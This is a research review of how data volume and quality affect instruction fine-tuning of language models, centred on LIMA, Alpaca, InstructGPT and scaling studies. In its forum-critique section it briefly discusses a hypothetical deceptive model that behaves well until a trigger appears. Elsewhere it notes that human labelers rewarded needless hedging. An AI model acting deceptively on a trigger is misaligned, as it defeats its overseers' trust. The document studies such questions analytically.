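# Data Volume versus Data Quality in Instruction Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models

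## What is instruction fine-tuning, and how are data volume and quality measured?

Instruction fine-tuning trains a large language model to answer requests reliably, using examples that each pair a request with a good response. Before this stage, the model can continue a text but often fails to answer a request. The stage takes little time and computation compared with the training that precedes it. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how much data it needs. Some report that about a thousand well-chosen examples suffice, and others that results keep improving with far more. Part of the disagreement is about how models learn, and part arises because researchers count data in different units and score the results with different tests.

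### From continuing text to answering

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes a vast body of text, much of it from the web, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model. Later training is called post-training, which usually starts with instruction fine-tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and continues with reinforcement learning.

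When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back for everyone to see (Axios, *An AI to follow instructions*, 2022). Together, that request and reply would make a typical training example. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios that plain GPT-3 might instead discuss gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts how the text would continue on a random webpage.

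*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, includes examples of GPT-3 continuing a prompt instead of following it. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog in ancient Greece, GPT-3 added three more story requests. Given a question about the purpose of a list in some computer code, it added four multiple-choice options and no answer. The researchers chose the prompts to illustrate this behavior but did not select the outputs, and they mention that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time. That is unsurprising because pretraining text contains plenty of questions with answers. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of webpages that list trivia questions and their solutions.

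OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the training as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, arguing that the whole procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. For the largest model, the supervised stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, about 0.13% of the 3,640 used for pretraining (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second). Such a small amount of compute and data limits how much new material a model can plausibly have learned, but it does not show what the training changed.

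### The training loss

Fine-tuning minimises a quantity called the loss. For a request x and a response made of tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, it is

`L = − sum over t of log p(y_t | x, y_before_t)`

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to token t of the response, given the request and the response tokens before it. The probability of the whole response is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the minus sign makes a lower value better. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore pushes the model to change mostly where the response differs from what the model would have written.

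Pretraining uses the same formula over all tokens of a document. In fine-tuning, the sum conventionally covers only the response, with the request as context. The usual reason, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that a loss on the request wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise requests instead of learning to respond to them.

The convention may not be the best choice. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, trained 525 models from five base models and three datasets, varying the weights on request and response tokens. The conventional setting did not give the best average score in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the best setting beat it by 6.55% on average. That figure overstates the gain, because the best of 35 settings was picked on the same benchmarks used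 to score it and would beat any fixed setting to some extent by luck. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, found that including the request in the loss helps mostly when requests are long and responses short, or when there are few examples.

In each training step, called a gradient update, the computer averages the loss over a batch of examples, calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce that loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly. An epoch is one pass over the whole dataset, so the number of updates is the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size.

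The loss on unseen examples is a poor guide to when training should stop. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs. The loss on unseen demonstrations got worse after the first epoch, the classic sign of overfitting, but human ratings of the model's answers kept improving. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, found no correlation between the loss on unseen examples and the quality of the model's answers, and chose among saved versions of the model by hand.

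### How dataset sizes moved

The first large collections reused existing research datasets. For FLAN, described in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues took 62 datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. They wrote ten instruction templates for each, which turned a bare sentence pair, for example, into a request to translate. Sanh and colleagues trained their model, T0, on a similar collection, with prompts from 36 contributors. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) lists estimated sizes for such collections.

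| Dataset | Year | Examples | Where the responses came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 2021 | 4.4 million | Existing research datasets |
| P3 (used for T0) | 2021 | 12 million | Existing research datasets |
| Flan 2022 | 2022 | 15 million | Earlier collections, combined and extended |
| InstructGPT demonstrations | 2022 | 12,725 | Human contractors |
| Self-Instruct | 2022 | 82,439 | GPT-3 |
| Alpaca | 2023 | 52,000 | text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model |

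OpenAI instead paid about 40 contractors to write responses. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0. On requests from OpenAI's customers, both models performed slightly worse than the one trained on the roughly 13,000 demonstrations. The researchers attributed this to academic datasets favouring tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up about 18% of customer use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison favoured the model trained on demonstrations, because some of them also answered customer requests. Still, it is early evidence that a large number of examples does not make up for training on the wrong kind of request.

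Using models to write the examples removed most of the cost of instruction data. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) started with 175 tasks written by people, showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time and had it write new ones, along with the answers. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) simplified the method and used a stronger model, text-davinci-003, as the teacher, which is the model that writes the responses used to train another model, the student. Generating the 52,000 examples cost less than $500. In a blind comparison by five of Alpaca's creators, the 7-billion-parameter student won 90 times and lost 89 times against its teacher. By 2026 developers were again training on millions of examples.

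### Three measures of volume

The most common measure of data volume is the number of distinct examples, but examples counted as distinct can share much of their content. Ten templates can turn one translated sentence into ten examples. Researchers also made many of the InstructGPT demonstrations by reusing an instruction with different sample cases.

Measuring datasets by tokens instead of examples can reverse their ranking by size. The InstructGPT training set has almost thirteen times as many examples as LIMA, which has 1,000, but its responses average only about 43 tokens, for a total of roughly 550,000. LIMA's responses total about 685,000 tokens because many are long forum answers and how-to articles. The two projects split text into tokens differently, so the totals are only roughly comparable, but LIMA, though known as a small dataset, still holds about as much response text as the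 InstructGPT set.

The number of updates measures how long a model was trained, regardless of how many distinct examples it saw. LIMA's 15 epochs in batches of 32 amount to about 470 updates, while FLAN used 30,000 updates of 8,192 tokens each. Researchers who enlarge a dataset but keep the number of epochs fixed also increase the number of updates, so they cannot tell whether more data or longer training helped. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by holding the product of epochs and examples constant, comparing 128 epochs on 400 examples with one epoch on 51,200.

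### Five parts of quality

*Correctness* is the most obvious property of a good example, and early machine-written data often lacked it. Self-Instruct reports that when one of its authors checked 200 examples, only 54% were valid throughout and 58% had an acceptable response. Training on the data nevertheless raised GPT-3's score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 on a measure of word overlap with reference answers, compared with 40.8 for an early InstructGPT. The paper suggests that even the faulty examples mostly had the right format. That seems to have been enough to get a base model to attempt the task at all.

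*Consistent style* means that the responses share a tone, length and layout. A model trained on another model's responses readily picks up their style. Alpaca's answers, for example, were shorter than ChatGPT's because the model that generated its training responses wrote short ones. *Prompt diversity* is how widely the requests vary in topic, task and wording. Wang and colleagues enforced it by adding a new instruction only if its word overlap with every earlier one was below a threshold.

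*Difficulty* is how hard the task is for the model being trained, and it can conflict with correctness. Kopiczko and colleagues found that a model learned about as well from written reasoning that ended in a wrong answer as from reasoning that ended in a right one. They suggest this may be because the wrong answers came from harder problems.

*Fit to the student* is how well an example suits a particular model, so inspecting the data alone cannot establish it. Training on the FLAN data improved models with 68 and 137 billion parameters on types of task absent from the training, but made models with 8 billion or fewer worse at them. Wei and colleagues suspected that the training tasks used up the small models' capacity. Longpre and colleagues later improved models with 3 billion parameters or fewer on unseen tasks, using a different architecture and a broader collection of training data, so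 size alone cannot explain the earlier decline.

### Yardsticks, and what judges favour

Since the loss does not track the quality of answers, researchers compare the answers directly. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. Human judges are the older standard. OpenAI's labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but they agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so small differences in win rate mean little. Some studies also report the share of responses that win or tie, which gives a higher figure.

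Language models are cheaper judges than human annotators. AlpacaEval, a common test of this kind, uses a language model to compare responses to 805 prompts with those from a fixed opponent model. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 78 to 79% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed among themselves, though the sample was only 50 comparisons. Interpreting a win rate requires knowing the opponent. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta, on the LIMA examples and measured a win rate of 33% against text-davinci-003 but under 3% against GPT-4.

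Other tests need no judge. IFEval consists of about 500 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word count. Each question in GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), AIME (competition mathematics with whole-number answers) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options) has a single right answer. These scores are objective, but they also depend on whether the model finishes its response, because an unfinished response gets no credit. In the experiments of Kopiczko and colleagues, models trained for one pass over their data finished only 24% of their responses.

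Whether a dataset appears to improve a model can depend on the evaluation. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B had a win rate near zero on AlpacaEval. Fine-tuning on LIMA's thousand examples raised it to 33%, but the model's average score on 18 conventional tests of knowledge and reasoning fell slightly, from 49.3 to 48.8.

Model judges also have known biases. Between two answers of similar substance, they tend to pick the one that is longer, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone, and a fluent answer with a mistake can beat a plain correct one. These biases can distort comparisons between datasets because fine-tuned models copy the length and style of their training examples. If one dataset has longer responses than another, the model trained on it will write longer answers and win more comparisons, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the dataset has better content. *Chasing Random*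 (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) therefore used length-controlled win rates, which estimate how the comparison would have gone if the answers had been equally long. This correction does not account for formatting, tone or fluency. Human judges can be biased too. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their labelers, who were instructed to value humility, had rewarded needless hedging.

A test checked by a program avoids these biases, but it cannot simply replace a judge. When Diddee and Ippolito compared models trained on different selections of examples, win rates on AlpacaEval, which uses a judge, were at best weakly correlated with accuracy on IFEval, which is checked by a program. At 10,000 examples the correlation was close to negative, and selections that scored higher with the judge tended to produce models that were worse at following checkable instructions.

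## Can a thousand examples make a good assistant?

The best-known case for small datasets is LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment". In May 2023, Zhou and colleagues, from Meta AI and three universities, fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers quite often judged LIMA's answers to be as good as or better than those of the leading assistants of the day. Zhou and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, later that year, and many studies of data quality have since used LIMA as their point of comparison.

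### How the researchers chose the examples

Zhou and colleagues wanted the requests to vary as much as possible and the responses to share one style, that of a helpful assistant. They took 750 of the examples from websites where people answer questions or post how-to guides and stories. They wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks.

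| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) | Share of response tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | 15% |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 530 | 15% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Reddit, r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 | 6% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 | 1% |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 | 10% |

Requests and responses together come to about 750,000 tokens. wikiHow supplied a fifth of the examples but about half of the response text. (Its share in training was a little lower than the table shows, because the researchers cut off texts at 2,048 tokens.)

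The researchers chose examples differently for each source. Stack Exchange is a network of 179 question-and-answer sites, and they sampled across it so that the largest sites would not dominate. Within each site, they took high-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone and kept the top answer if it scored at least 10. They then automatically removed answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers. For wikiHow, they drew a category and then an article from it, using the title as the request and the article as the response. The most popular comments on Reddit are often jokes, so the researchers picked stories there by hand. They kept a uniform tone in the examples they wrote themselves, often acknowledging the question before answering it, because early experiments had shown that this helped. In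 thirteen of these examples, they wrote a full or partial refusal of a harmful request.

The figure of 1,000 understates the labour involved. Volunteers had already written, voted on and edited most of the material, and Zhou and colleagues say the main drawback of building such a set is the mental effort, which is hard to scale up.

The researchers tested a version of the model from between the fifth and tenth of the 15 epochs, after only about 160 to 310 gradient updates. They chose it based on its answers to 50 requests they had set aside.

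### How people rated the answers

The test used 300 requests, 70 from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit and 230 written by a second group of the researchers. LIMA and five other models each answered every request once. Three of the five were commercial assistants as they stood in April 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. The fourth was DaVinci003, the OpenAI model that had generated Alpaca's training responses. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer. Zhou and colleagues made the fifth by fine-tuning the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

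Crowd workers compared two answers at a time and marked one, or neither, as significantly better. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the same instructions and pairs.

| Opponent | Human judges: LIMA wins / ties / loses | GPT-4 as judge: LIMA wins / ties / loses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% / 25% / 57% | 19% / 15% / 66% |
| Claude | 24% / 22% / 54% | 14% / 23% / 63% |
| Bard | 33% / 25% / 42% | 27% / 26% / 47% |
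| DaVinci003 | 44% / 21% / 35% | 54% / 23% / 23% |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% / 21% / 26% | 64% / 19% / 17% |

In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues report that human judges preferred LIMA or called a tie on 43% of prompts against GPT-4, 58% against Bard and 65% against DaVinci003. Counting ties in a model's favor makes whichever model is being described look better. By the same measure, GPT-4 matched or beat LIMA on 82% of prompts, and Bard did so on 67%. With ties excluded, LIMA won only 24% of its comparisons with GPT-4 and 44% of those with Bard. Judges called a tie when they saw no significant difference between two answers, which does not mean the answers were equally good.

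The margins against Bard and DaVinci003 are not conclusive either. LIMA's win rate against DaVinci003 was nine percentage points higher than its loss rate, and Bard had the same lead over LIMA. If each of the 300 prompts counts as one independent judgment, two equally good models would show a gap that large by chance seven or eight times in a hundred. LIMA's 27-point lead over Alpaca is far too large to explain by chance. This comparison is also the most informative in the study, because both models started from the same base model and Alpaca was trained on 52 times as many examples.

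Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers on their own merits. They rated half as excellent, another 38% as meeting the request and 12% as failing. For 43 of these requests, the training set contained an example in a similar format, such as a letter or a piece of advice. The other seven had no such match, so the researchers added 13 more like them. Of those 20 answers, 45% were excellent and 20% failed. LIMA therefore handled unfamiliar formats reasonably well, though the sample was very small. The test was also not fully independent of the training data, because the two groups who wrote the training and test prompts had "significant contact" beforehand, as a footnote in the paper acknowledges, and shared some assumptions about what a request looks like.

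### What changed when the data changed

LIMA alone cannot show which feature of its data mattered, so Zhou and colleagues trained a series of smaller, 7-billion-parameter models, varying one feature of the data at a time. They used at least 2,000 examples per model because training models of this size on 1,000 was less stable. ChatGPT graded five answers to each test prompt for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6.

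"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the effect of response quality by comparing models trained on 2,000 filtered and 2,000 unfiltered Stack Exchange answers. The model trained on the filtered set scored 3.83, and the other scored 3.33. To test the diversity of requests, the paper compared the filtered Stack Exchange set with 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose requests are all how-to questions. The wikiHow model scored 3.49. To test volume, the paper enlarged the filtered Stack Exchange set in steps from 2,000 examples to 32,000, and the score stayed flat. A shortage of training does not explain this, because the larger sets also brought more gradient updates.

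The experiment cannot show how much of the half-point gain from filtering came from better content and how much from longer, tidier answers. Filtering removed every answer under 1,200 characters, so the two sets differed in length as well as quality. The grading instructions also reserved a score of 6 for answers that used headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and gave a 5 to equally insightful answers without clear organisation. The comparison with wikiHow has a similar weakness. As Zhou and colleagues concede, the two websites differ in more than the variety of their questions.

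The result on volume applies only to adding more examples of the same kind. All 32,000 examples came from the same network of sites and passed the same filters, so the later ones contained little that was new to the model. Adding a missing kind of example had a very different effect.

LIMA's training set contained only single requests with single responses, no conversations. In ten live conversations, the model could still refer back to earlier turns, but in six of them it failed to follow the user within three exchanges. The researchers then collected 30 dialogues, ten of their own and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comment threads, and trained a new model from the base version on all 1,030 examples. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 of 42 turns to one of 46. Earlier, with 994 examples, the model could not reliably follow requests that prescribed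 a structure. After the researchers added six examples with such constraints, including a product page with set headings, it could write a marketing plan with the sections the user had listed, although the training data contained no marketing plan.

The researchers graded only ten conversations, and did the grading themselves, but the improvement is large. Thirty dialogues hold far too little text to teach a model how conversations work, so the base model must have learned that from pretraining, and the examples made the behaviour reliable. This is arguably better support for the researchers' theory than the comparison with GPT-4. It also qualifies the figure of a thousand examples. If each missing kind of behaviour needs its own handful of examples, the number required depends on how many kinds of behaviour the assistant should have.

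### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain why so little data could be enough. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment here means training a model to serve its users, and a subdistribution of formats is roughly one of the many ways of writing in the web text the model was trained on. A base model can continue a text as a forum quarrel, a news report or a patient explanation, and under this hypothesis fine-tuning mainly teaches it to choose the patient explanation.

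The LIMA paper infers that if alignment is largely a matter of style, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to "sufficiently tune" a base model. It tests this inference with LIMA and concludes that the model's performance "strongly supports" the hypothesis.

The corollary supports the hypothesis only to the extent that other explanations can be ruled out, since a small dataset could produce well-liked answers even if the hypothesis were false. In particular, even if a thousand examples add no new ability, a million might. The study did not test this, since its largest dataset was Alpaca's 52,000 examples and it rated responses only by how good they seemed to human or model judges.

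Judges may mistake style for ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, released in the same month as LIMA, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens of its conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Yet on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving, the imitators did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. One imitator explained a technical algorithm in ChatGPT's layout, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but got the content completely wrong. Raters without the relevant expertise could easily miss such errors.

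This finding undermines the suggestion that LIMA came close to GPT-4, because LIMA's evidence consists of the same kind of ratings. But it fits the hypothesis itself rather well. Training on far more data than LIMA used changed the models' style but not their knowledge, while moving to a larger base model improved both the ratings and the test scores. One result fits it less well. When Gudibande and colleagues trained on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers that resembled a particular test of factual knowledge, accuracy on that test rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's. They did not establish whether the model had learned new facts or only how to retrieve and phrase the ones it already had.

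Another possibility is that judges preferred LIMA to Alpaca because its answers were longer. Alpaca's training responses are short, while LIMA's average nearly 700 tokens. *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Instruction Fine-Tuning* tests this idea directly by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 longest examples in Alpaca, all of them machine-written. With GPT-4 as judge, the resulting model won 46.3% of comparisons with a LIMA-trained model and lost 28.3%. It beat a model trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples by 72.4% to 15.2%. A thousand examples were again enough to produce the preferred model, even though they were chosen only for length.

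### Retesting LIMA's data

*LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned two base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, either on the LIMA examples or on one of two larger sets made up mostly of short questions and answers. It scored the models on 34 conventional benchmarks, which the original LIMA study had left out, and had GPT-4 compare their answers to LIMA's 300 test prompts. On the benchmarks, the LIMA models improved on the base models but scored lower than those trained on the larger sets, especially in reading comprehension. But GPT-4 preferred the 30-billion-parameter LIMA model to one trained on 56,200 examples 60.7% of the time. The LIMA models' answers tended to be wordier and to use bullet points, and Jha and colleagues did not check how far length explained the preference.

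Jha and colleagues then tested whether the larger sets did better on the benchmarks because of their size. They drew 1,000 examples at random from the 56,200, and the 30-billion-parameter model trained on them matched the one trained on the full set. For the smaller model, 5,000 random examples out of 59,300 were enough. The larger sets apparently did better because they resembled the benchmarks. When the researchers added LIMA to the random samples, the models did about as well on the benchmarks as those trained on the full sets. GPT-4 also preferred the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the combined data to the one trained on LIMA alone 65.1% of the time. Each model came from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

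These results support the claim that a few thousand examples can achieve a lot, but weaken the claim that careful curation is the reason. A larger experiment by Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), reported in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...*, had similar results. They cut ten datasets to 1,000 examples each and compared their effects on ten base models across 12 benchmarks. Training on LIMA brought no substantial gain over training on random samples from Alpaca or UltraChat, a collection of machine-written conversations.

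The result of any such comparison depends heavily on the learning rate and how long the model trains. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, repeated the comparison between LIMA and the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples under 16 combinations of learning rate, schedule, batch size and number of epochs. The Alpaca examples won on all three sets of test prompts under some combinations, and LIMA won on all three under others. The settings could matter more than the data. On one set of 180 prompts, a model trained on LIMA beat another trained on LIMA with different settings by 146 to 27. The best settings for both datasets used 15 epochs, as Zhou and colleagues had. Seven of ten studies that trained Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 general examples stopped after three epochs, so some of them probably underestimated what a small dataset can do. At the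 best settings, Moon and colleagues found the long Alpaca examples arguably better than LIMA.

A preference between two general-purpose datasets is weak evidence about ability, so it doesn't settle whether fine-tuning teaches only style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that models do much better on mathematics and multi-step questions when fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of the task itself than on LIMA's 1,000 examples. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) concludes that style-like changes account for much but not all of alignment. More recent work restates the hypothesis in terms of how much information fine-tuning must add, which makes it easier to test.

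### The forum critique and its replies

*MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, an early response on the forum LessWrong, called the LIMA paper "straightforwardly misleading" and objected to its merging of wins and ties. The post estimated how the judges would have split if they had been forced to choose, assuming that preferences follow a bell curve and that ties are the cases near the middle. By this estimate, the judges would have chosen LIMA 29% of the time against GPT-4, 34% against Claude, 45% against Bard, 54% against DaVinci003 and 64% against Alpaca. These figures are slightly closer to even than those from dropping the ties, but the order and the winners are the same.

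The post's main complaint was that Zhou and colleagues had run no standard benchmarks. The author argued that users care whether a chatbot can pass a law exam or write working code, and that rating 300 answers is a poor substitute for testing this. The comparison also left out much of what RLHF is for. Developers use it to make harmful or false output rare, and a model that gives slightly nicer answers on average but abuses the user one time in ten would still win a preference test. Zhou and colleagues did test LIMA on 30 sensitive prompts, but they had written most of these themselves and did not try them on the other models.

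Commenters challenged the demand for benchmarks. One pointed out that the knowledge and common-sense tests named in the post measure capabilities, which alignment training is not expected to improve. The author agreed and said the tests were only examples of using the standard test for whatever one wants to measure. Another commenter thought human evaluation was better than most benchmarks because test questions may have leaked into training data and many tests are badly designed. The same commenter added that GPT-4 was a very hard opponent because it was the strongest model available.

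The commenters were right that a low benchmark score would not have refuted the hypothesis, but benchmarks could still have tested one of its predictions. If capabilities come from pretraining, then LIMA and the Alpaca model, which share a base, should have scored about the same on tests of knowledge, however the judges rated their style. Zhou and colleagues already had the models they needed to check this.

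The post also argued that the hypothesis is probably false. A base model has learned to imitate all kinds of writers, including deceptive ones. A small set of good responses is equally consistent with an honest writer and with a deceptive one who behaves well until some trigger appears, so fine-tuning on that set cannot rule out the second. The author thought that RLHF might, because it no longer trains the model purely to predict text. One commenter objected that the hypothesis does not say tuning will eliminate bad responses. The author replied that the corollary is about tuning a model "sufficiently", and that the hypothesis fails if the corollary does, but conceded that the paper never defines the word. LIMA answered 80% of sensitive prompts safely, and if that counts as sufficient, the corollary may well hold.

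Another exchange in the comments shows why that definition matters. A product developer could take 99.7% alignment to mean that 997 answers in 1,000 are good, but someone worried about catastrophic failures would need it to mean a 99.7% chance that the model never fails, whoever uses it and however hard they try to break it. LIMA's evidence concerns only the first meaning, and its rate of good answers was much lower than 99.7%. Zhou and colleagues wrote that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often lead to a weak response, and that LIMA was less robust than commercial products.

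## Does performance keep rising with more examples?

Zhou and colleagues saw no gain when they enlarged their training set from 2,000 forum answers to 32,000, but they measured only helpfulness, as rated by a language model. Researchers who count correct answers usually find that more data keeps helping, although each further gain takes far more examples than the last. Developers of open models have also moved to larger training sets. LIMA had 1,000 examples, and a recipe that Amazon researchers published in September 2026 has nine million.

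### How accuracy grows with data

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on one kind of task at a time. The training sets held 7,500 maths problems from GSM8K, 2,700 factual questions (many requiring two steps to answer), 10,000 coding examples, and general instructions from two collections, Conifer (5,000) and Dolly (15,000). The researchers trained a fresh copy of each base model for each training size, using 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples as far as the data allowed, always for three epochs. They then tested each model on the kind of task it was trained on, such as new GSM8K problems for maths or IFEval for instructions.

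The scores closely followed a power law:

`P = a × D^(1/b)`

Here P is the score in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and task. The constant a is the score the curve gives for a single example, and b sets how fast the returns diminish. Ten times as much data multiplies the score by 10^(1/b). For Llama-3-8B on mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so ten times as much data multiplies accuracy by about 1.35. The curve gives 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500. Doubling the accuracy takes about 200 times as much data.

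The same calculation for the other fitted values of b gives these multipliers for a tenfold increase in data:

| Task | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.52 |
| Multi-step questions | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| Instructions, trained on Conifer | 1.21 | 1.28 | 1.26 |
| Instructions, trained on Dolly | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| Coding | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.38 |

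A high multiplier often reflects a weak starting point. On the fitted curves, going from 1,000 to 10,000 maths examples adds about 17 percentage points for Llama-3-8B but only 8 for Llama-2-7B, which has the higher multiplier. The base model also matters more than the number of examples over this range. Llama-3-70B's fitted curve reaches about 69% after 1,000 maths examples, while Llama-3-8B's reaches only 62% after 7,500.

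The two rows for instructions use the same test, IFEval, and differ only in the training data. Conifer's requests set explicit constraints, as IFEval's do, whereas a typical Dolly request just asks a question, such as how to start running. Each extra Conifer example therefore raised the IFEval score more than an extra Dolly example did, and the benefit of adding data depended on how well the data suited the task.

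The power law cannot hold indefinitely, since for Llama-3-8B on mathematics it would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples. It may also be too steep within the tested range. The researchers trained for three epochs at every dataset size, so the model received 375 gradient updates with 1,000 examples and about 1,400 with 7,500. Moon and colleagues got the best results from 1,000 general examples with 15 epochs, so three epochs may well have undertrained the models on the smaller sets. Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation for the trend, since a similar trend appeared on GSM1k, a private set of new problems in the style of GSM8K.

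### Preferred answers and correct answers

The study also compared two copies of Llama-3-8B, one trained on 1,000 examples from LIMA and the other on 1,000 examples of the tested task. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged their answers using the prompt from the LIMA study.

| Test | Correct: LIMA model / task model | Judge preferred: LIMA model / task model / neither |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% / 46.5% | 84.4% / 0.24% / 14.2% |
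| Multi-step questions | 21% / 36% | 20% / 57% / 23% |

On mathematics, the LIMA model got about a third as many answers right as the model trained on maths examples, yet the judge preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4% of the time. LIMA's examples teach a conversational style of explanation, while the maths examples teach a terse series of sub-questions and answers, followed by a marker and a number. The judge apparently rewarded the chatbot style even for problems with a single right answer. On the multi-step questions, it preferred the more accurate model, so win rates sometimes track correctness, but not reliably.

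Skill at mathematics explains only part of the gap between 14.7% and 46.5%, because the maths-trained model had also practised the exact format of the test. Its fitted curve gives 36% after 100 examples, so about two thirds of its lead over the LIMA model came from those examples. The later rise, from 36% to 62% as the set grew to 7,500, is harder to attribute to format.

An analysis of the mistakes supports this reading. The researchers collected wrong answers from Llama-3 models trained on no examples, 100, 1,000 or the full set, and had GPT-4o check each answer separately for formatting errors, faulty reasoning and, in mathematics, wrong calculations. Formatting errors levelled off by 100 examples, but reasoning and calculation errors kept falling up to the full set.

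Raghavendra and colleagues also report that the total number of mistakes correlated more closely with reasoning errors than with formatting errors (r² of 0.98 against 0.93 in mathematics). This adds little, because a wrong answer in the right format nearly always contains a faulty step, so reasoning errors will naturally follow the total. The stronger evidence is that the total kept falling after the formatting had stopped improving. A hundred examples were enough to teach the style, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but not to reach the model's best performance. It is still unclear whether the extra examples taught new reasoning or made the model apply its existing reasoning more reliably, and the researchers allow for both.

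They also tested the hypothesis's claim about knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's training text ends, and wrote two questions about each: one directly about the event and one that required a further step, such as naming the father of the singer in the news. After fine-tuning on the events, the base model answered 37% of the two-step questions correctly, while a copy that had first trained on older multi-step questions answered 55%. When the researchers put the event in the prompt instead, the base model scored 34% and the copy 71%. Training on the older questions had made the model better at using new facts, which is more than a change of format, though it still often made up details of the events.

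### Chat, mathematics and code

A year earlier, Dong, Yuan and colleagues had found that different abilities need different amounts of data (*How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, 2023). They fine-tuned LLaMA models on fractions of three datasets, from 1/256 to the whole. They used 110,142 solutions to GSM8K problems for mathematics, the 20,022 examples in Code Alpaca for code, and 86,060 examples for general chat from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots. They tested code on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and chat on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten.

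| Fraction of data | Chat examples | MT-Bench, 7B / 33B | Maths examples | GSM8K, 7B / 33B | Code examples | HumanEval, 7B / 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 336 | 4.00 / 2.30 | 430 | 12.7% / 29.2% | 78 | 5.5% / 14.0% |
| 1/64 | 1,344 | 5.11 / 5.99 | 1,720 | 22.7% / 44.6% | 312 | 9.1% / 18.6% |
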